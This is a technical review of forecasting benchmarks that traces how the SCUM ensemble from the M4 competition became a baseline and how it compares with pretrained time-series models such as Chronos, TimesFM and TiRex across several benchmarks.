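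The M4 organisers compared SCUM and other entries with Comb. SCUM came sixth, and researchers who later used it as a baseline could already have known this. Whether that biases a test depends partly on how closely the new test data resemble M4.

M5's benchmark was partly fixed in advance and partly chosen afterwards. The organisers released all 24 candidate benchmarks with the data, but the most accurate one could be identified only after the test period ended. Comparing entrants with that benchmark made their results look worse than comparing them with any of the others would have.

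Five entries did better than SCUM in M4, so accuracy alone can't explain why SCUM became a baseline. Convenience probably matters more. Running the winner or the runner-up on new data requires training a machine-learning model first, while SCUM only requires fitting four models that were already in public software.

Researchers also cited SCUM's result as evidence for simple averaging before they used SCUM. *FFORMPP* (2019) presents a method that predicts how well each of 12 models will do on a series, then averages the forecasts from the four with the best predicted performance. It cites Petropoulos and Svetunkov to justify the plain average. For comparison, it uses the mean and the median of all 12 models' forecasts. These are statistical ensembles similar to SCUM, but with three times as many members.

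Comb spread beyond the competitions. *Model Monitoring and Dynamic Model Selection in Travel Time-series Forecasting* (2020) describes a system that monitors six models, a random forest and five of M4's ten benchmarks, including Comb. *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* (2022) proposes a combination as a reference method for solar forecasting because combinations had done so well in M4. It calls this method COMB, but it combines the simple solar forecasting methods in that study instead of Comb's three exponential smoothing methods.

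### Stored forecasts and new code

One way to reuse an M4 method is to download the forecasts that the competition published. Cawood and van Zyl built new ensembles this way from the M4 forecasts of ARIMA, Theta, damped exponential smoothing, Comb and the winning hybrid. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares TimesFM-3, a pretrained model from Google, with classical methods. Its test on M4's 48,000 monthly series includes Comb and the published forecasts of the ten best entries. Rescoring the downloaded files reproduced the published M4 results.

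Stored forecasts can't change, so everyone who uses them compares against the same SCUM results. But they exist only for M4's series and test periods. M4 is also public, so the training data of models trained since 2018 may include it.

Running SCUM on new data requires code. Petropoulos and Svetunkov wrote it in R, but most people who build neural forecasting models work in Python. StatsForecast, a Python library from the company Nixtla, has fast automatic versions of ETS, CES and ARIMA as well as DOTM, so a user can fit all four and take the median of their forecasts in about a dozen lines of code.

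Those dozen lines omit the original's separate ETS package for weekly and hourly data and its 5,000-observation limit on DOTM. The library can also substitute Seasonal Naive when a model fails on a series, so the median then includes a forecast from a method outside SCUM.

### How the recipe changed

The table compares the original with later versions.

| Version | Members | Combining rule | Limits |
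|---|---|---|---|
| M4 entry, in R | ETS, CES, ARIMA, DOTM | Median at each step, also for interval bounds; negative values become zero | DOTM uses the last 5,000 observations |
| Built by a user in StatsForecast | AutoETS, AutoCES, AutoARIMA, DOTM | Median, which the user codes | None unless the user adds them |
| fev-bench | SCUM, from StatsForecast 2.0.1 | Median | All models use the last 1,000 observations; seasons of at most 200 steps; 6 hours per task |
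| aeon's *SCUM* | AutoETS, AutoCES, non-seasonal AutoARIMA, DOTM | Median, point forecasts only; negative values become zero by default | DOTM uses the last 5,000 observations |
| AutoGluon's StatEnsemble | AutoETS, AutoARIMA, AutoTheta | Median | 6 hours per run |

The Python library aeon has a SCUM class, and its documentation describes how the class differs from the M4 entry. The class uses one ETS routine for all frequencies and produces no prediction intervals, so it can't serve as a baseline for probabilistic forecasts. Its ARIMA model also doesn't include seasonality.

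The median reduces the effect of the non-seasonal ARIMA but doesn't remove it. Suppose the three seasonal models forecast 148, 150 and 154 for December, when sales peak, and ARIMA forecasts 100. The median is 149, the mean of the two lowest seasonal forecasts. For a quiet month, the seasonal models forecast 58, 60 and 64, and ARIMA again forecasts 100. The median is 62, the mean of the two highest seasonal forecasts. Including ARIMA therefore lowers the forecast at the peak and raises it in the trough, so the ensemble forecasts a seasonal swing of 87, whereas the median of the three seasonal models alone would give 90.

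Two of aeon's default settings can also lead to mistakes. The season length defaults to 1, which means no seasonality. Negative forecasts are set to zero by default, so a user forecasting winter temperatures, for example, would need to turn that rule off. The class also keeps the name SCUM when users replace its four members with their own models.

*AutoGluon-TimeSeries* (Shchur, Turkmen and colleagues, 2023) uses a baseline that departs further from the original SCUM. The paper tests Amazon's AutoGluon–TimeSeries library, which automatically fits and combines many forecasting models, against several baselines on 29 datasets. One baseline, StatEnsemble, takes the median of the forecasts from three StatsForecast models. It omits CES and uses an automatic Theta model in place of DOTM. Shchur and colleagues included it because such ensembles had been competitive in forecasting competitions despite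 their simplicity. It was also a natural comparison for their own method, which learns a weight for each model from validation data.

StatEnsemble takes the median of three forecasts, which is the middle one. If ETS forecasts 100, ARIMA 104 and Theta 110, StatEnsemble forecasts 104. SCUM adds CES and averages the middle two of the four forecasts, so CES would change the result even if its forecast were far from the others. SCUM would forecast 107 for any CES value above 110, and 102 for any value below 100.

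Using three members instead of four probably reduces accuracy only slightly. For equally accurate models whose errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, the median of three has about 89 percent of a single model's error variance, compared with 86 percent for the median of four. This makes the typical error less than 2 percent larger. CES was the least accurate of SCUM's members in M4, so leaving it out may reduce accuracy even less. But a difference of 2 percent can matter when a new model beats its baseline by only 2 or 3 percent.

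The version of SCUM in *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same members but uses only the last 1,000 observations of each series to avoid long runtimes. That limit allows more than 80 years of monthly data, but only about six weeks of hourly data or 17 hours of data recorded every minute.

The benchmark's version of SCUM also caps the season at 200 steps. A weekly cycle in hourly data has 168 steps, which fits. A daily cycle has 288 steps in five-minute data and 1,440 in one-minute data, so SCUM can't model the daily cycle at either frequency. Thirteen of the benchmark's 100 tasks use five-minute or one-minute data. The M4 entry had no such cap, but it only had to forecast data that was hourly or less frequent.

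The result tables in fev-bench list SCUM as "Stat. Ensemble", almost the same name that the AutoGluon paper gives to its median of three forecasts. The two papers also share a first author and both use StatsForecast, so a reader could easily mistake the two sets of scores for results from one method.

### What current benchmarks include

Developers of pretrained models now mostly test them on shared collections of forecasting tasks, whose makers also run the baselines. Only some of these makers include a statistical ensemble.

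| Benchmark or study | Statistical ensemble | Single classical models |
|---|---|---|
| fev-bench | SCUM | ETS, ARIMA, Theta, Drift, Naive, Seasonal Naive |
| *Foundation or Formula?*, on M4 | Comb and the combinations among M4's ten best entries | Theta and Naive2, among others |
| TempusBench | None | ARIMA, exponential smoothing, Theta, Croston, Seasonal Naive |
| TS-Arena | None | Naive, Seasonal Naive, Simple Moving Average, Seasonal Average |

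fev-bench reports how much each model reduces error relative to Seasonal Naive, whose forecasts also replace those of any model that crashes or runs out of time. It includes SCUM, single statistical models, task-specific neural networks and tree-based methods as competitors. Because it runs SCUM alongside ETS, ARIMA and Theta, readers can see how much of SCUM's accuracy comes from combining forecasts.

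*Foundation or Formula?* uses the older methods to compare new results with the published M4 results. This is the most direct continuation of the competition, because the new model is tested on the same official test period as the benchmark that the organisers announced in 2018 and the entries that beat it.

*TempusBench* (Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues, 2026) instead runs each classical model on its own, in a benchmark of 53 models and 73 new datasets. Goktas and colleagues are concerned that other benchmarks compare pretrained models with badly configured rivals, since the accuracy of a method such as ARIMA depends heavily on its settings. They therefore try different settings for each model on a series of validation windows and keep the settings with the lowest mean absolute error.

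Careful tuning makes single models stronger baselines, but it doesn't replace an ensemble. In M4, the sMAPE of SCUM's best member, DOTM, was 2.6 percent higher than SCUM's. A new model with an sMAPE 1 percent higher than SCUM's would have beaten all four members but lost to the median of their forecasts, and a benchmark with only single models would not have shown that loss.

GIFT-Eval, a widely used 2024 benchmark with 97 tasks, covers statistical, neural and pretrained models. Goktas and colleagues mention Seasonal Naive among its baselines. They argue that comparing a pretrained model with Seasonal Naive reveals little about the model's strengths and weaknesses, because Seasonal Naive fails wherever seasonality is weak.

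TS-Arena is a live platform where models forecast values that don't exist yet, so no model can have trained on the answers. Its baselines are deliberately very simple. The *Models* page lists four rule-based baselines with no learned parameters, alongside 27 versions of pretrained models. It describes the baselines as an "interpretable floor" that every pretrained model should beat, and says that if a model can't beat Seasonal Naive, "something is wrong". A model could comfortably pass this test of minimum accuracy and still be less accurate than a forecast made with a dozen lines of StatsForecast code.

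## What comparisons of pretrained models with SCUM have found

The first pretrained models were roughly as accurate as SCUM, and which was more accurate depended on the test data. The best models of 2025 clearly beat SCUM on broad benchmarks, but on long monthly series from M4 they only match the forecasts that Petropoulos and Svetunkov submitted in 2018.

### The 2024 exchange over Chronos

Chronos forecasts time series with a language-model architecture. It divides a series by its average absolute value, sorts each scaled value into one of about 4,000 equal-width bins between −15 and 15, and processes the bin numbers as if they were words. The model samples the next bin, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the forecast is complete. Generating 20 forecasts this way gives 20 possible futures, and their median at each time step is the point forecast. The largest version, Chronos-T5 Large,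 has 710 million parameters.

Soon after Chronos was released in 2024, Nixtla's *A Statistical Ensemble of traditional methods is 10% more accurate* compared it with SCUM on 12 datasets. These were the yearly, quarterly and monthly series of M1, M3 and the Tourism competition, a small "other" group from M3, and the yearly and quarterly series of M4. Chronos had not been trained on any of them. About 90 percent of the more than 50,000 series came from M4. Nixtla reported that SCUM was faster than Chronos and scored 10 percent better on CRPS and MASE and 11 percent better on sMAPE. Nixtla had an interest in the result, since it maintains StatsForecast and sells its own pretrained model, TimeGPT.

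In April 2024, Oleksandr Shchur of the Chronos team proposed a larger version of the test in *Extend Chronos evaluation to all 28 datasets from the paper* (2024). It covered 28 datasets and more than 200,000 series, adding energy, retail, health, weather and other data to the competition series. He kept Nixtla's task definitions and metric code where he could, but summarized the results with the geometric mean of relative scores. He concluded that Chronos was about as accurate as the ensemble.

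Nixtla never added the extension to its comparison. In May 2024, Azul Garza of Nixtla closed Shchur's request because it depended on changes Nixtla had proposed to the extension, and invited him to reopen it later. Neither side had shown that the other's numbers were wrong.

Both tests probably used a faulty version of Chronos. In the third version of their paper, Ansari and colleagues report an off-by-one error in the step that turns predicted bins back into numbers. Fixing it improved the results significantly without retraining. That version also added SCUM as a baseline, so the scores it reports are the best record of how the corrected Chronos compares with SCUM. The table gives the results on the 27 zero-shot datasets, along with those of PatchTST, a task-specific model.

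| Model | Relative MASE | Average rank, MASE | Relative WQL | Average rank, WQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.810 | 8.222 | 0.684 | 7.037 |
| Chronos-T5 Large | 0.823 | 8.481 | 0.645 | 8.333 |
| SCUM | 0.838 | 8.204 | 0.728 | 10.093 |

Chronos, SCUM and PatchTST are very close on point forecasts. Chronos's relative MASE is 1.8 percent lower than SCUM's, while SCUM places first by average rank, only 0.018 ahead of PatchTST. Chronos and SCUM differ more on probabilistic forecasts. Chronos's relative WQL is 11 percent lower, so it was better at estimating the range of likely outcomes.

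### How the choice of datasets decides the winner

The near-tie on MASE combines two opposite results. The next table shows Chronos-T5 Large's MASE divided by SCUM's on ten of the eleven competition datasets among the 27. A ratio above 1 means SCUM was more accurate.

| Dataset | Chronos | SCUM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 yearly | 4.301 | 3.571 | 1.20 |
| M1 quarterly | 1.713 | 1.602 | 1.07 |
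| M1 monthly | 1.090 | 1.023 | 1.07 |
| M3 yearly | 3.106 | 2.703 | 1.15 |
| M3 quarterly | 1.181 | 1.135 | 1.04 |
| M3 monthly | 0.857 | 0.827 | 1.04 |
| M4 yearly | 3.606 | 3.013 | 1.20 |
| M4 quarterly | 1.216 | 1.145 | 1.06 |
| Tourism yearly | 3.755 | 3.276 | 1.15 |
| Tourism monthly | 1.761 | 1.441 | 1.22 |
| **Geometric mean** | | | **1.12** |

SCUM beat Chronos on all ten. Chronos's error was 12 percent higher on average, or equivalently, SCUM's was 10.5 percent lower. That nearly matches Nixtla's figure, so the mistake in the Chronos code does not explain Nixtla's result.

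SCUM's lead was largest on yearly data, at 17 percent, compared with 6 percent on quarterly data. This may be partly because none of the 28 datasets used to train Chronos contained yearly or quarterly series. The missing training data can't fully explain the result, since Chronos did much better on quarterly data than on yearly data.

The same calculation on 13 of the other 16 datasets gives a different picture.

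| Dataset | Chronos | SCUM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, hourly electricity load | 0.617 | 1.308 | 0.47 |
| NN5, daily cash withdrawals | 0.573 | 1.052 | 0.54 |
| Car parts, monthly sales | 0.906 | 1.157 | 0.78 |
| M5, daily retail sales | 0.944 | 1.096 | 0.86 |
| ETT, hourly transformer data | 0.735 | 0.850 | 0.86 |
| Dominick, retail | 0.818 | 0.891 | 0.92 |
| Australian electricity, half-hourly | 1.333 | 1.427 | 0.93 |
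| FRED-MD, monthly economic data | 0.500 | 0.492 | 1.02 |
| Hospital, monthly patient counts | 0.810 | 0.748 | 1.08 |
| CIF 2016, monthly banking data | 0.986 | 0.907 | 1.09 |
| ETT, 15-minute transformer data | 0.741 | 0.673 | 1.10 |
| Covid deaths, daily | 42.550 | 33.595 | 1.27 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 2.375 | 1.749 | 1.36 |
| **Geometric mean** | | | **0.91** |

Chronos's error was 9 percent lower on average, but the two models split the datasets seven to six. Across both tables, SCUM was more accurate on 16 of 23 datasets, but its average error was slightly higher because its few losses were large.

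These averages imply that SCUM beats Chronos on relative MASE when competition datasets make up more than about 46 percent of a test, and that Chronos wins below that share. Each side's headline result followed from its mix of data, since competition datasets made up all of Nixtla's test but only 11 of the 27 datasets, or 41 percent, in the Chronos paper.

The average for the competition data is more reliable than the average for the other group. Treating the datasets as a random sample gives a rough 95 percent interval of 7 to 17 percent for SCUM's lead on the competition data. For the other group, the interval runs from a Chronos error 24 percent lower than SCUM's to one 9 percent higher, so Chronos's lead there could be due to chance.

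That lead depends on only two datasets. Without ERCOT, which has eight series, and NN5, which has 111, the average ratio for the remaining eleven is 1.01. SCUM may also have run with the wrong season length on NN5. Ansari and colleagues write that they used a season of seven days for daily data, but their results show identical scores for Naive and Seasonal Naive on every daily dataset where both ran, except the exchange rates, which cover only business days. Identical scores would be almost impossible unless the season length was 1. If SCUM had the same setting, it forecast daily retail sales, as well as the cash withdrawals in NN5, without a weekly cycle.

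Chronos's design probably explains some of its losses. It sorts the scaled values of a series into bins about 0.007 wide. For a currency whose average rate is 1.00, that is more than the rate moves on many days, so Chronos can't represent small changes. Its MASE on exchange rates was worse than even Naive's 1.874.

Weighting the 23 ratios by number of series instead of equally puts Chronos about 4 percent ahead overall, but doesn't settle which is better. M4's yearly and quarterly series count for much more under this weighting, which favours SCUM, while the Dominick retail data, where Chronos was ahead, contain more than half of all the series.

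The results split the same way on WQL, with a larger advantage for Chronos outside the competitions. Across all eleven competition datasets, Chronos's WQL was on average 7 percent higher than SCUM's. Across the 15 other datasets that SCUM completed, Chronos's WQL was on average 22 percent lower.

### A second test on competition data

In *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* (2025), Olivares, Wolff and colleagues, most of them from Amazon, tested pretrained models on 15 datasets from M1, M3, M4 and Tourism, data that Nixtla had used earlier. They also trained several neural networks themselves, on 1.58 billion retail series and on synthetic data, to rule out overlap with the test data. Olivares is a co-author of StatsForecast, which supplied the statistical models.

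The statistical ensemble is a variant of SCUM that averages the forecasts of the same four models instead of taking their median. It also combines the models' variances assuming that their errors are independent, which is unlikely when all four forecast from the same history.

Olivares and colleagues conclude that ARIMA and SCUM beat the pretrained models by 8.2 percent on a CRPS-based score and by 20 percent on MASE. These figures leave out Google's TimesFM because its training data included M4. The comparison includes Chronos-Bolt, a faster successor to the first Chronos, but none of the stronger models released in 2025.

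The MASE claim does not fit the detailed results. Olivares and colleagues write that neural models never had the lowest MASE on any dataset. Yet their own PatchTST, pretrained on the retail and synthetic data, had a lower MASE than the ensemble on ten of the 15 datasets. These include the three large groups of M4:

| M4 group | Ensemble | Pretrained PatchTST |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.814 | 0.700 |
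| Quarterly | 0.838 | 0.795 |
| Monthly | 0.811 | 0.800 |

The ensemble's clearest wins were on monthly tourism (0.333 against 0.865) and quarterly tourism (0.539 against 0.912). The CRPS-based scores were closer on M4, with 0.115 against 0.121 for yearly data and 0.096 against 0.095 for monthly data. The study therefore suggests that a statistical ensemble was still competitive on this kind of data, but it does not support a general lead of 20 percent.

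### The 2025 models on fev-bench

The strongest evidence that pretrained models now forecast better than SCUM comes from fev-bench, a benchmark of 100 tasks. Shchur and colleagues ran nine pretrained models and SCUM on it, and all nine had a lower average error than SCUM. The nine include Chronos-2 (Amazon), TimesFM-2.5 (Google), Toto (Datadog), Moirai-2.0 (Salesforce), and TiRex, which uses a recurrent network instead of the usual transformer.

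The benchmark scores probabilistic forecasts with the scaled quantile loss (SQL), which uses the same penalties as WQL but divides each series' loss by the denominator of its MASE, so that series with large values don't dominate. The table gives relative scores and, in brackets, how each model's error compares with SCUM's.

| Model | Relative MASE | Relative SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.645 (−23%) | 0.527 (−34%) |
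| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.698 (−17%) | 0.578 (−27%) |
| TiRex | 0.700 (−16%) | 0.574 (−28%) |
| Toto-1.0 | 0.718 (−14%) | 0.592 (−25%) |
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.728 (−13%) | 0.607 (−23%) |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.735 (−12%) | 0.611 (−23%) |
| SCUM | 0.836 | 0.793 |
| ARIMA | 0.884 (+6%) | 0.787 (−1%) |

These margins are far larger than the 1.8 percent that separated the first Chronos from SCUM. On probabilistic forecasts, SCUM was no better than ARIMA alone. ETS had a relative SQL of 1.268, much worse than Seasonal Naive, and its poor forecast ranges may have made SCUM's ranges worse.

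To measure uncertainty, Shchur and colleagues draw 100 tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recompute the comparison. They repeat this 1,000 times and use the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025) report that these intervals rule out a tie between Chronos-2 and each of its rivals, including SCUM, but that TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 are too close to each other to separate.

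The intervals are probably too narrow, because the method treats the tasks as independent. Fifteen of the tasks come from one collection of cloud-monitoring data, and four use the same ERCOT electricity series at hourly, daily, weekly and monthly frequency. A model that does well on one task in either group will probably do well on the others in that group. Still, only a very large correction would remove a gap of 23 percent.

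The mix of data again favours the pretrained models. Only 17 of the 100 tasks use monthly, quarterly or yearly data, compared with 15 of the 27 in the first Chronos paper and at least 11 of Nixtla's 12. To check the effect, Shchur and colleagues gave six frequency groups equal weight, which raised the share of monthly or less frequent data to a third. Chronos-2's lead over SCUM on SQL then fell from 34 to 27 percent, and Moirai-2.0's from 23 to 16 percent. Giving the seven subject areas equal weight left Chronos-2 ahead by 30 percent, so neither reweighting changed the winner, unlike in 2024.

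Chronos-2 also has information that SCUM can't use. On 42 of the 100 tasks, it can draw on other variables that change over time, such as promotions or weather. Without them, its relative SQL on those tasks rises from 0.530 to 0.591, which would reduce its lead over SCUM across all 100 tasks from 34 to about 30 percent. Most of the lead must therefore come from something other than these variables, and models such as TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 beat SCUM using only the past values of each series.

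Part of the gap may arise because SCUM was run with shortened histories and capped seasons, and because it failed to finish some tasks.

### The newer models on the data of 2024

The 27 datasets from the first Chronos paper are another way to measure progress. Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 and its rivals on them, with Seasonal Naive as the only statistical baseline. SCUM's relative scores from 2024 use the same datasets and the same divisor, but they can be compared with the newer results only roughly, because the runs were separate and some of the newer models had trained on part of the data.

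| Model | Relative MASE | Relative WQL |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.735 (−12%) | 0.534 (−27%) |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.767 (−8%) | 0.576 (−21%) |
| Toto-1.0 | 0.777 (−7%) | 0.581 (−20%) |
| TiRex | 0.778 (−7%) | 0.583 (−20%) |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.796 (−5%) | 0.607 (−17%) |
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.802 (−4%) | 0.591 (−19%) |
| SCUM, 2024 run | 0.838 | 0.728 |

The leads on MASE are at most about half as large as on fev-bench. Two other recent models in the same test, TabPFN-TS and Sundial, had relative MASEs of 0.895 and 0.905, so their point forecasts were less accurate than SCUM's. Chronos-2 had not been trained on any of the 27 datasets, and its lead over SCUM is much larger than that of the first Chronos.

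The lead disappears on M4's monthly data. *Foundation or Formula?* compares five pretrained models, including TimesFM-3 from August 2026, with the original competition entries on 1,000 monthly series. For SCUM, it uses the stored 2018 forecasts.

| Method | OWA | MASE | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 runner-up | 0.831 | 0.889 | 9.85 |
| TiRex | 0.855 | 0.916 | 10.77 |
| SCUM | 0.858 | 0.916 | 10.46 |
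| Chronos-2 | 0.860 | 0.917 | 10.69 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 | 0.929 | 10.69 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.864 | 0.922 | 11.03 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.900 | 0.971 | 11.91 |

The four newest pretrained models are within 1 percent of SCUM on OWA. A test on the ranks counts two methods as different only if their average ranks are more than 1.04 apart. By that test, SCUM differs from Chronos-Bolt but not from any of the other four. The sample adds further uncertainty, because the M4 entries' OWAs on these 1,000 series differ by up to 0.03 from their published scores on all monthly series, more than the gap between SCUM and any of the newest models.

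The sample contains only series with at least 120 months of history, and half have more than 23 years. Such series suit SCUM because they have one seasonal cycle and plenty of data to estimate it. When the study gave the models only the last 24 months, pretrained models were more accurate. TiRex had a MASE of 1.027 and TimesFM-3 1.046, compared with 1.096 for a plain average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA. With 48 months, the average scored 0.955, level with the best pretrained models. The study didn't test the 24-month differences for significance. A plausible reason for them is that two years of monthly data contain only two examples of each month, and automatic software rarely fits a seasonal model to so little data.

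A smaller test forecast 101 monthly economic series for January 2025 to June 2026, after the end of TimesFM-3's documented training data, so the model could not have memorized the outcomes. ARIMA alone did best, with a MASE of 0.540. The average of the Theta, ETS and ARIMA forecasts and TiRex both scored 0.556, and TimesFM-3 scored 0.607. None of these differences was statistically significant. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average error because it extended recent movements, such as the 2024 cuts in interest rates, much too far.

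On simulated data, TimesFM-3 was more accurate on average than two simple ensembles of classical models. The study generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, some of which fit no classical model, and forecast 12 steps ahead. TimesFM-3 had an average MASE of 1.439, compared with 1.656 for the mean of Theta, ETS and ARIMA and 1.712 for their median. It was significantly better than the mean in 27 of the 36 combinations of process and series length, and significantly worse in three.

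The ensemble was a weak baseline in that simulation, however, because one of its members failed badly. On a process with a slowly changing seasonal pattern, Theta's MASE reached 4.16, while Seasonal Naive's was close to 1. ARIMA alone was much harder to beat, with nine significant wins over TimesFM-3 and 11 losses. Three-member ensembles are also only variants of SCUM, and one bad member influences the mean of three forecasts more than the mean of four.

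### Where only single statistical models were run

Ansari and colleagues compare Chronos-2 with ARIMA, ETS and Theta on GIFT-Eval, but not with an ensemble of the three. All three had a higher MASE than Seasonal Naive. The best of them, ARIMA, had a relative MASE of 1.074, compared with 0.698 for Chronos-2, 0.705 for TimesFM-2.5 and 0.724 for TiRex.

These results don't include SCUM, but its score can be estimated from how it compared with ARIMA in other tests. SCUM's MASE was 5 percent lower than ARIMA's on fev-bench and 8 percent lower on the 27 zero-shot datasets. If it were also 8 percent lower on GIFT-Eval, SCUM's relative MASE would be about 0.99, and Chronos-2 would still be about 30 percent better. GIFT-Eval emphasizes high-frequency series and long horizons, where SCUM is seriously limited by modeling only one seasonal cycle, so a lead of that size would be weak evidence of how the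 two compare on yearly or monthly business data.

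## What it means to compare on equal terms

A pretrained model can beat SCUM because it forecasts better or because the test is uneven. A test is uneven if only one side may combine models, if researchers set up one side with more care, or if one side was trained on the test data. The way researchers score failed runs can also favour one side.

### Four models against one

SCUM runs four models, while a pretrained model is usually a single network. The developer of such a network could object that SCUM's score reflects both the quality of its members and the gain from combining them. Combining did reduce errors in M4, where even SCUM's best member had errors about 3 percent larger than SCUM's.

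The usual reply is that a user chooses between procedures. Someone who needs next month's sales supplies a history and gets back a forecast, and the number of parts in between makes no difference to how useful the forecast is. Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, put this formally. They treat a model as a function $f$ that turns a history of $T$ values into forecasts for $H$ steps at $Q$ quantile levels. An ensemble applies a combining function $g$ to $M$ such models:

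$$\bar f(y_{1:T})=g\big(f_1(y_{1:T}),\dots,f_M(y_{1:T})\big)$$

The ensemble $\bar f$ takes the same input as a single model and returns the same kind of output, so the two can be compared directly.

What counts as a single model is also unclear. The first Chronos takes the median of 20 sampled futures. Automatic ETS fits many variants and keeps one, which Bosch and colleagues also treat as a way of combining models. Google's benchmark settings for TimesFM-3 forecast each series twice, once as it is and once with its sign reversed, and average the two. The settings also stop forecasts of non-negative series from falling below zero. In *Foundation or Formula?*, they lowered TimesFM-3's OWA on M4's monthly data from 0.862 to 0.857, which moved it from just behind SCUM (0.858) to just ahead.

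The objection to using an ensemble as the baseline is stronger when researchers want to know whether a network's architecture captures patterns that ARIMA misses. They should then compare the network with ARIMA alone, because the gain from combining forecasts would make the result harder to interpret. But beating ARIMA doesn't show that anyone should use the network instead of SCUM.

### Ensembles of pretrained models

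Another way to meet the objection is to let both sides combine forecasts. *TimeCopilot* (2025) describes a forecasting tool that combined Chronos-2, TimesFM and TiRex, then adjusted the quantiles so that a higher one never fell below a lower one. This ensemble did best overall on the 97-task GIFT-Eval benchmark among the entries that outsiders could reproduce.

Combining pretrained models probably improves accuracy only modestly, because they learn from overlapping data and tend to make similar errors. If three equally accurate models had errors with a correlation of 0.9, averaging their forecasts would reduce the error variance by about 7 percent and the typical error by about 3 percent. That 3 percent is more than the gap between TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex on fev-bench, but far less than Chronos-2's 23 percent lead over SCUM there. Giving both sides an ensemble would therefore probably widen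 the newest models' lead a little.

A plain median may not be the best way to combine such models. Bosch and colleagues tested 33 combination methods on 50 datasets, using a pool of 11 models: Seasonal Naive, ETS, Theta, five neural networks, two tree-based models and Chronos-Bolt. The table shows the average error of some of these methods on probabilistic forecasts, relative to the median.

| Method | Relative error |
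|---|---|
| Median of the 11 forecasts | 1.000 |
| The model with the best validation score | 1.001 |
| Average weighted by past performance | 0.963 |
| Linear model with learned weights | 0.947 |
| Several learned combinations, themselves combined | 0.945 |

The median did as well as choosing the model that scored best on validation data, but learned weights reduced the error by another 5 percent. This pool was much more uneven than SCUM's, since it included Seasonal Naive alongside large networks, so weighting had more room to improve on the median. Still, the result suggests that pretrained models could be compared with stronger ensembles than SCUM.

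### How leaderboards treat ensembles

GIFT-Eval accepts an ensemble as one entry. With each entry, submitters include a small file giving the model's type, such as "pretrained" or "deep-learning", and whether it has trained on test data. The leaderboard's existing code, visible in a proposed change called *ADD tempo ensemble* by idevede, lists entries that declare no such leakage first and then sorts by average rank on MASE.

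The categories mainly reflect how a model was trained. *Toto 2.0* (2026) explains that "finetuned" on this leaderboard covers any entry that uses the benchmark's training data, including ensembles and systems run by AI agents. The paper's ensemble learns separate weights for its members in each of 20 combinations of frequency and horizon. It came first on every metric, with one tie, ahead of the fine-tuned Toto 2.0 model alone.

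*TW3Cast* (2026) describes a router that chooses among several fine-tuned pretrained models. The router also competes as a single entry against 129 others that had complete results in mid-September 2026.

M4 and fev-bench also let single models and ensembles compete directly. A rule against comparing ensembles with single models would exclude SCUM, which combines four models, and also the entry that *Toto 2.0* reports at the top of GIFT-Eval.

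### Whether the baselines were set up well

Critics of pretrained models have a different complaint about fairness, which is that the statistical baseline may be poorly implemented. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman (2026) advises organisations to check this first. Hyndman co-developed the automatic ARIMA and ETS procedures that many of these tests use, and so has a stake in how they perform.

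The advice draws on Bergmeir (2024), in *LLMs and Foundational Models*. According to Hyndman, Bergmeir found that papers routinely compare pretrained models with "under-tuned or de-ensembled versions of classical methods" and then claim to outperform them. De-ensembling means running ARIMA or ETS alone instead of in a combination. In a talk that year, *Fundamental limitations of foundational forecasting models*, Bergmeir argued that common evaluation practices can hide the models' limitations.

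Without SCUM among the baselines, Chronos-T5 Large's lead over the best classical baseline would have looked about three times as large. On the 27 zero-shot datasets, the best single classical model was Theta, with a relative MASE of 0.875, followed by ARIMA at 0.908 and ETS at 0.953. Chronos-T5 Large scored 0.823, which is 6 percent better than Theta but only 1.8 percent better than SCUM.

Ansari and colleagues also took slightly more care with some of the neural baselines. They ran most models, including the classical ones, at default settings, but they tried two loss functions for the neural networks PatchTST and DLinear and kept the better one for each. They also changed a setting of LLMTime, which forecasts by prompting a language model with digits, after seeing its last predicted value drop too far. They report no similar adjustments to the classical models.

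For hourly data, they describe a 24-hour season, whereas Petropoulos and Svetunkov used a full week. If SCUM was run with the 24-hour setting, that may partly explain its poor result on hourly electricity load in Texas.

The software used to fit a model can also affect its score. *Foundation or Formula?* refitted some of its classical models in R to check the StatsForecast results. The two sets of results mostly agreed, including on the classical models' worst failures. But on 96 observations with a changing seasonal pattern, ETS had a MASE of 2.41 in StatsForecast and 1.04 in R. The seasonal pattern hardly changed in the StatsForecast fit but adapted quickly in the R fit.

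The comparison on M4's monthly data largely avoids these problems because it uses Petropoulos and Svetunkov's original forecasts. SCUM had an OWA of 0.858 there, and the study's own StatsForecast ensemble, an average of ETS, ARIMA and DOTM, had an OWA of 0.867. On these data, at least, the rebuilt ensemble was only about 1 percent worse than the original, and that difference combines the effects of new software, the missing CES model and the use of a mean.

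### What tuning and preprocessing can add

*Foundation or Formula?* also estimated how much better ARIMA could do with ideal tuning. On simulated ARIMA data, it gave one version of the model the true number of past values and past errors, leaving only the coefficients to estimate. This version beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 combinations of process and series length. With only 24 observations, automatic ARIMA's error was 10 to 14 percent larger than this version's on the three non-seasonal processes. Forecasters don't know the true numbers for real data, so these results are closer to an upper limit than to what careful tuning would achieve.

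Preprocessing is also part of the set-up. In *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026) tested 11 models on about 29,000 M4 series, more than four fifths of them quarterly. They switched four transformations on or off in every combination: variance stabilization, seasonal differencing, ordinary differencing and rescaling. This gave 16 pipelines and about 5.1 million experiments.

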